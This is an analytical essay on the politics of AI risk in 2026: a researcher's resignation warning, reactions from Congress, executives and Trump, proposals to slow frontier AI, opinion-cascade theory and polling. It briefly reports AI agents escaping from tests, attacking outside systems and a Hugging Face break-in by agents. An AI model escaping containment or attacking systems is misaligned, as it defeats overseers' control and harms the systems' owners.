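Governments now treat this expertise as something to bargain with. At Macron's meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's help to other countries, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to her country's own institute. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, by Granados Hernández, finds that officials in both Washington and Brussels respect the British institute. Both capitals could turn to it after the Hugging Face break-in because Sunak's government had created it as well as holding a conference.

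The International AI Safety Report also continued, with a second edition in February 2026, just before a summit whose declaration did not address the report's subject. The thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned at Seoul did not last, because they depended on ministers returning to them, whereas the British institute had staff and a budget, and the report had a chair and a publication date. The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks fared better, partly because California made publishing them a legal duty for large developers in September 2025. The British institute still has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

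## Why one warning spread: September 2026

The public alarm that preceded the Trump-Xi talks, the New York hearing and Macron's Paris Call began with a post on X. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Better-known people had given similar warnings, some that same summer, with much less effect.

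### From the resignation to Trump's reply

Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Much of his thread dealt with why they carry on. According to the Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

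Coxon posted at 8:04 on a Tuesday evening, Eastern time. At 9:27 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The times come from *Follow the Power*, an essay by Alexander Muse, a commentator hostile to Coxon's cause who writes as Amuse on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates Hubinger's reply to Wednesday, which was already the date in Europe.

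The thread had 123 million views within 24 hours, according to Muse, and Understanding AI put the figure above 170 million a week later. X counts repeat views, so fewer people saw it than these totals.

Politicians responded the next morning. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in support of the bill to ban superintelligence that he had announced five days before the resignation. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, lists what other members of Congress did that Wednesday. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal regulator. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked for urgent talks with China. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in at Hugging Face.

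Most of them already had a record on the subject, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether Coxon changed anyone's mind. Ted Cruz's reaction is better evidence. In May 2025 he had asked witnesses to agree that heavy regulation would be disastrous, but now he told a daytime television audience that "this is scary stuff". He hoped to make progress on a bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was preparing on nuclear and biological threats. Still, some of the activity began before Coxon posted anything. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before to discuss a select committee on AI.

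On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, both because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because of the Hugging Face break-in. According to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), he feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

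Amodei wanted to slow AI development, not halt it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided China did not use the time to overtake. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China.

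Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Their agreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. This differs from Amodei's proposal because a company can still use a model it withholds to help build the next one.

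President Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts in which he called the push to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that the whole thing was a hoax. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put fear of AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Later in the call he was a little less categorical, saying that "we have to do things, and we have to do them prudently", without stopping an industry, according to *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026).

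Trump also suggested that China might be behind the calls to slow down. But China had dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile of Coxon.

The party leaders in Congress also took sides. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on Sunday that holding an emergency session would mean losing the race with China. On Monday Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The House had four working days left before the election campaign, so a bill was unlikely to pass. Two weeks later, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

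### What the companies proposed next

The executives' agreement in September did not specify how much they should slow down or how anyone would verify it. The promise about evaluators was easier to keep because each company could act alone. Anthropic gave staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in November.

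On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

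Such limits require a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation and doesn't depend on a particular set of exam questions.

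Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. That training can make an agent much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could still make its agents more capable.

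Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit on the wrong quantity could let the dangerous abilities keep growing. But the companies can't verify a slowdown without some measure, and Anthropic had been the first to ask for one. Amodei, meanwhile, had turned to governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it.

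### Why earlier warnings had less effect

Jan Leike was better placed than Coxon to give this warning. He co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence until he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate committee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks. All three warnings made news, but no member of Congress demanded a special session in response.

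What they said and did explains some of the difference. Leike complained about a company's priorities and went to work for Anthropic within weeks, so a reader could take his departure as a dispute between rivals. Sharma warned of a peril with several causes, and he left to write poetry. Coxon named one danger and a date, accused both leading companies, and said he was leaving the industry. He had also been building the models rather than working on safety, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher".

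Circumstances had also changed. Since early summer, companies had been disclosing cases in which their AI agents escaped from tests or attacked outside systems. Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had already alarmed the White House in May. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that officials considered overseeing models before their release, and that Trump then weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after industry leaders objected. The week before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had told journalists that its newest model amounted to AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

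Many Americans were also angry at the same companies for building data centres near their homes. That anger gave people who had never thought about superintelligence a reason to believe the worst of the industry, though it is not evidence about superintelligence itself. With an election eight weeks away, candidates needed something to say about an issue in the news, but campaigning also took them out of Washington, where they could have passed a law.

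The quick confirmation from inside Anthropic was probably more important than the election. Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI think it might kill everyone by 2030. Outsiders can check that claim, even though they can't check the prediction itself. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it within 83 minutes, gave a number and admitted that there was no plan. By contrast, when Leike resigned from OpenAI, Altman had replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do", which committed Altman to very little.

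All this explains why a warning could spread in September 2026 better than it explains why Coxon's did. Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development. In July Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier", and late that month Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. They had more authority than Coxon and spoke during the same summer of incidents, about the same data centres, before the same election. Unlike them, Coxon had made a personal sacrifice and written a sentence anyone could understand. He may also have been lucky. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

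### Thresholds and hidden beliefs

Mark Granovetter's threshold model helps explain sudden rises in signatures on open letters. It also shows how one warning can have a bigger effect than another while changing people's willingness to speak by less. Suppose ten lawmakers all privately fear losing control of AI, and each will say so once a certain number of the others have. That number is the lawmaker's threshold. One lawmaker has a threshold of zero and speaks first. Two warnings could each change a single lawmaker's threshold, and the one that changes it by less could still lead more lawmakers to speak.

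| | The ten thresholds | Average | Lawmakers who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| First warning: a 9 becomes a 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Second warning: a 2 becomes a 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |

Without a warning, only the first lawmaker speaks, because each of the rest needs at least two others to speak first. The first warning sharply lowers the number that the most cautious of the ten needs, but only to two, so still no one else speaks. The second warning has little effect overall, but it makes one lawmaker willing to speak second. Two speakers are enough for the third to join, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have spoken.

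Sanders fits the role of the first lawmaker because he had been warning about superintelligence for months, largely alone. The model also allows for the earlier warnings from Leike, Saunders and Sharma to have mattered a great deal. They could have lowered many thresholds without setting anything off, leaving a gap that Coxon happened to close. In that case, someone counting speeches would have credited only Coxon.

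Granovetter took thresholds as given, but the economist Timur Kuran proposed an explanation of where they come from in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People often hide what they think when honesty would lose them friends, votes or a job, a habit he called preference falsification. Hiding a view is uncomfortable, but so is being punished for expressing it, and the punishment gets milder as more people say the same thing. Each person therefore has a point at which speaking becomes easier than staying silent. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised even their opponents, who had not known how many of their neighbours agreed with them.

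Coxon described the AI industry in nearly the same terms. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but admit their fear in private. Some of what followed supports him. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that Altman disclosed that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and that several other people who had left AI companies publicly explained why. But the belief was hardly a secret, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023. Most of the public had not been paying attention until September, so they could have missed it without anyone hiding it.

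Kuran's theory may fit Congress better, because legislators risk ridicule if they say they worry about extinction, and AI executives usually don't. But the evidence is thin, because nobody recorded what members privately thought before 8 September. A simpler explanation also fits the timing. Hundreds of politicians were looking at the same post on Wednesday morning, and if each reacted to Coxon rather than to one another, the result would look just like a cascade. Copying is more plausible for those who spoke up several days later, after dozens of their colleagues had.

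If the theory is right, it also works in reverse, so once Trump had called the fear a hoax, Republicans who shared it had a new reason to keep quiet. Basu reports that people inside AI companies worried that warnings of catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump.

### Whether advocates arranged it

David Sacks thought the episode was staged. He had left the White House after a year as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, and he had endorsed a political operation of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. On *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, he pointed out that Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts, according to a French translation in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had published its story before the thread appeared, so somebody had briefed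 the paper in advance. Advocacy groups with a common funder had been among the first to repost the thread. Cruz also shared posts in which users asked whether Coxon had coordinated with such groups.

According to Muse's essay, the Journal's story went up 18 minutes before the thread, and the first three people to repost Coxon with comments all did so within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who all work for groups that campaign or publish on AI risk. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy supporter of AI safety work, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The link between Tallinn and Wildeford's group is looser, because the $1.6 million grant Muse cites is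 to the AI Policy Institute rather than the AI Policy Network.

Coxon told the Journal that he had decided to leave on his own and had then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He told Fox News that he had worked with no one. Both statements can be true only if he was telling Fox about the decision and not the announcement. The early story is strong evidence that someone planned the announcement, and the people who advised him were quick to spread it, but giving a newspaper an exclusive is ordinary practice. Sacks went much further, suggesting that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Muse, who agrees with Sacks on most points, does not endorse that suggestion and concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

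Planning explains the first half-hour better than it explains the following week. Organised advocates were also around in 2024 and February 2026, but they could not make Saunders or Sharma famous. The thread also soon reached people with no obvious connection to the network. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) names the investor Bill Ackman and the journalist Alex Berenson among those who reacted. Even Sacks did not think Sanders had planned any of it, and Muse points out that a legislator with a bill ready can use a viral warning without being asked.

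The argument about motives is harder to settle because the same facts support opposite explanations. Muse thinks Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford. Sacks believes the real target is open-source AI, because a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban models that anyone can download, which can't be withdrawn once released. *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* (Kobie, 2026) covers the suspicion that the alarm was hype ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. But a slowdown could make those shares less valuable, and Trump asked why executives would seek rules that might cripple their own companies. The objection about open models deserves an answer whether or not there was any coordination.

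Proof of coordination would make the early reposts weak evidence of how worried strangers were, and would mean Coxon might have been partly repeating advocates' views when he seemed to be reporting his own. But whether the warning spread through coordination or spontaneously does not affect how serious the danger is. People organise campaigns around true claims as well as false ones, and 170 million views show only that the claim was interesting.

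Sacks had a stronger point when he asked what new evidence Coxon had brought. Coxon had brought almost none, and when *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." He rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Better evidence came from elsewhere. Hubinger admitted, against his employer's interest, that Anthropic had no plan, and the Hugging Face break-in was a real event that didn't depend on anyone's resignation.

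### Jensen Huang's criticism

Huang objected to the prediction itself, but he was more generous to Coxon than Sacks was. At the conference where Trump telephoned him, he called Coxon courageous but said the panic offered a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. That Friday, he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%" and called it irresponsible to scare people with predictions "not grounded in science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. He also suspected the AI leaders asking for a slowdown of having "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

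Huang is right that no scientific method produces a probability of extinction, but that also applies to his own estimate of zero. His forecast is much more confident than Hubinger's, which is compatible with a nearly 90 percent chance that humanity survives the decade. Huang also has a financial interest, because companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Huang responds that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely.

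Huang said that worried companies should pause on their own, and that courts should apply existing laws on product liability and computer hacking. It is fair to suggest a pause to executives who say their product might kill everyone, though Coxon's complaint was that each of them expects a less careful rival to take the lead. Existing laws suit incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim could sue, and Hawley proposed something similar at his hearing two weeks later. But liability deters a company only if someone can take it to court afterwards, so it can't protect against extinction.

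## What the public believes about AI risk, and how much it cares

In September 2026, most Americans said they were worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but almost none named AI as the country's biggest problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the threat to survival. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* poll, which lets people name any problem, "advancement of computers/technology" got 1 percent.

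The gap exists mainly because the two pollsters asked different kinds of question. Timing may also have contributed. Gallup dates its poll 1 September, and its September interviews have usually run until mid-month, so some people probably answered before Jacob Coxon's resignation made news on the 8th. But that can explain only a little of the gap, because voters still ranked AI far below living costs on the eve of the November election.

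### Prompted concern and open questions

Quinnipiac's question was prompted, meaning that people heard a danger described and then chose how concerned they were. People can easily say they are concerned about AI while also being concerned about war, cancer and the price of food. Gallup's question is open, with no list to choose from. In September people gave about 1.3 answers each, so they left out most of what worried them. If every voter ranked AI fifth among their worries, all of them could say they were concerned in a prompted poll, yet none might mention AI in an open one.

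*The Argument*, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters about both AI extinction risk and their political priorities in late May and early June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *NEW POLL* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everybody else. Rounding makes these fractions approximate, but they are close to each other. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had very little to do with treating it as a political priority.

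Asking about a fear for the first time can also make it look new. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time in April 2026. Nearly 52 percent feared that AI would harm politics, the third most common fear, and nearly 50 percent feared that it would harm the economy. But this was also the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI, so its appearance on the list doesn't show that anyone had become more afraid.

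Gallup's 1 percent probably understates how many people had AI in mind. Gallup sorts answers into categories, so it may count someone who says that AI is taking jobs under unemployment, and someone who blames a data centre for an electricity bill under the cost of living. Worry about jobs is common. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

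But only so much worry about AI could be counted under other categories. Unemployment got 1 percent and corporate corruption less than half a percent, so even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be only 2 or 3 percent. The cost of living (13 percent) and poor leadership (30 percent) could include more, but most people who complain about prices or the president are presumably not thinking about AI. The technology category may also include complaints about phones and social media.

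Politics crowds out other answers, including AI, more in the United States than in most countries. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's main problem in 2025, politics was the most common answer in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The environment, including climate change, also got 1 percent in September 2026, so an issue can evidently be the subject of decades of summits and legislation even when few Americans call it the country's biggest problem.

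Politicians still have good reason to give more weight to salience than to prompted concern, because each voter has only one vote to cover every issue. A member of Congress who opposes a popular AI rule loses a vote only if AI outweighs everything the voter dislikes about the other candidate. If 1 percent of a district's 300,000 voters decide on AI, at most 3,000 votes are at stake, and some may favour the member's side. That could settle a close race, but most races aren't close. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that elites and institutions mostly determine policy while an issue has low salience, and that campaigns can change policy by raising its salience.

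### The polls of September 2026

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) report three other national polls from the weeks after Coxon's resignation.

| Poll | Date in September | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
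| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | Published on 18 | US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17 to 20 | 1,277 adults, online | Worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried |
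| Quinnipiac | Published on 30 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both reported 73 percent, but for different beliefs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, someone who worries only about fraud or lost jobs could agree that companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. Quinnipiac asked about survival, but respondents needed very little confidence to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" it. Politico's question gave no date for the destruction of humanity, so a person who called it almost certain may have been thinking of the year 2500.

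Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Nearly three quarters were concerned about survival, but only a third worried more about losing control of AI than about its misuse.

Measured support for a pause depends on the options a poll offers. Politico's pollster offered two, and 48 percent said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing seem to prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in the Reuters/Ipsos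 poll 55 percent thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

About half of respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible because a person can distrust an executive in general and still believe him when he says his own product is dangerous.

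### Whether concern has grown

Pollsters can only track changes in opinion by asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI is rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults this question in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, YouGov (2025) compared answers from March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked it again in the spring of 2026. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024. Gallup (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026) have repeated broader questions.

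| Share of US adults who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in December | 37% in March, 43% in June | 45% in April |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative (YouGov) | | 34% in December | 40% in March, 47% in June | 46% in April |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
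| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Pew) | | 64% | | 71% in June |

Concern about extinction fell after 2023 and then recovered. A YouGov poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 5. So the fall to 36 percent and the recovery to 45 percent were probably real, but the differences among 43, 45 and 46 percent could be chance. In April 2026 Americans were about as worried as they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. Gallup found the same dip and recovery. This pattern looks more like Anthony Downs's cycle, in which alarm fades and sometimes revives, than steadily growing public awareness of a danger.

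All of these readings come from before September 2026. The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45 percent in April and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September could be due entirely to Quinnipiac's softer wording, rather than to the alarm. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's question about the end of the human race got 46 percent that April and 43 percent that November. The softer wording therefore added about 30 points in 2023, when opinion was hardly moving.

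Answers to the questions that pollsters repeated across September 2026 changed little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent. That was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

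YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew a more dramatic conclusion from its poll for *The Economist* that month. Some attitudes may well have shifted. But a high number on a new question is not enough evidence that September's warnings persuaded a large part of the public that AI might end humanity, since most Americans were already willing to say in 2023 that it might.

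### Other countries, and November

The first wave of warnings did coincide with a clear change in Britain. YouGov (2023), which had tracked the question for six years, found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023. Open questions again give a lower figure. When researchers in a later British survey asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any, about 9 percent mentioned AI, against 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear weapons and 37 percent for pandemics.

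AI is also a low priority for the public in some countries besides Britain and America. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In Russia, Naked Science, a science publication, and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears of losing control of AI were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda, 59 percent thought them definitely or probably justified and 31 percent thought them exaggerated. Older people were more worried, with 68 percent of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. In YouGov's American poll of April 2023, by contrast, younger people had seemed more concerned.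 One poll cannot show whether Russians' concern was rising or falling that autumn, but this one does show that the fear extended beyond the countries whose companies were issuing the warnings.

American polls from just before the midterm election on 3 November mostly measured voters' priorities. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the top issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Nearly two months of warnings, hearings and quarrels with the president had not made AI a leading issue. People did hold firm views on local data centres, however. In a different poll cited in the same article, 72 percent opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

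### What persuades people, and what makes them act

Campaigners who want voters to care more about AI disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, tested this in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The researchers had participants read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

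On the trial's index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index is relative, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of participants were ready to act. The trial did capture some behaviour as well as intentions, since more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. News also seems to have affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments during the week when the misuse of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images received the most coverage.

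Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar result by testing messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers give three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. These explanations come from earlier psychological research, and testing which message does best can't show which explanation is right, or whether the extinction message was just badly written. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and another works for a campaign agency, so they are in a position to carry out the strategy they recommend.

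They also have to explain why nuclear war frightened people into political action without having happened. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected opinion and policy, but reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, the obstacle is the lack of anything like extinction in living memory, rather than extinction as such, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face might gradually provide some comparable experience.

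The events of September 2026 fit the paper only partly. The paper found little sign that warnings of extinction had held the public's interest, and web searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Then Coxon's blunt warning reached a huge audience, and 69 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. Yet AI did not become a leading election issue, which is more consistent with the paper's findings.

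Behaviour outside experiments points the same way, though it is weaker evidence. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. The Pennsylvanians also had a specific project to stop and a local decision to influence, while the London protesters had no obvious official to appeal to.

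A warning of extinction can still change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

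Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most; nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

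This audience was far from typical, since it had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers had given on a similar question in 2023. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and they may have been less impressed. There was no comparison group, the second survey immediately followed the talk, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. The study is still decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of people who are new to the subject, at least in the short term. It did not measure whether any of them would vote differently, and *The Argument*'s poll gives little reason to assume they would.

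### Whether the public leads or follows

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people get their political views from elites and accept arguments mainly from those on their own side. Attentive voters in both parties move together when party leaders agree, and split along party lines when the leaders disagree.

The AI polls roughly fit this pattern. In 2023, before the parties had taken clear sides on extinction, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. In Politico's poll of September 2026, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In the *Economist* poll a week later, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump had called the fear a hoax on 14 September, midway through the Politico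 poll and several days before the *Economist* poll.

Trump probably did not create the partisan gap, though. In YouGov's poll that spring, 51 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans already expected AI's effects on society to be negative. The gap's apparent growth from 10 points to 24 in September may come from the wording, because "very serious" is a higher threshold than "moderate". Gallup also found before the election that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so some of the difference may have little to do with AI. Sixty percent of Trump's voters still saw a risk that he was dismissing. Other figures on the right, including Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz, were taking the danger seriously, so Republicans had leaders on both sides of the issue.

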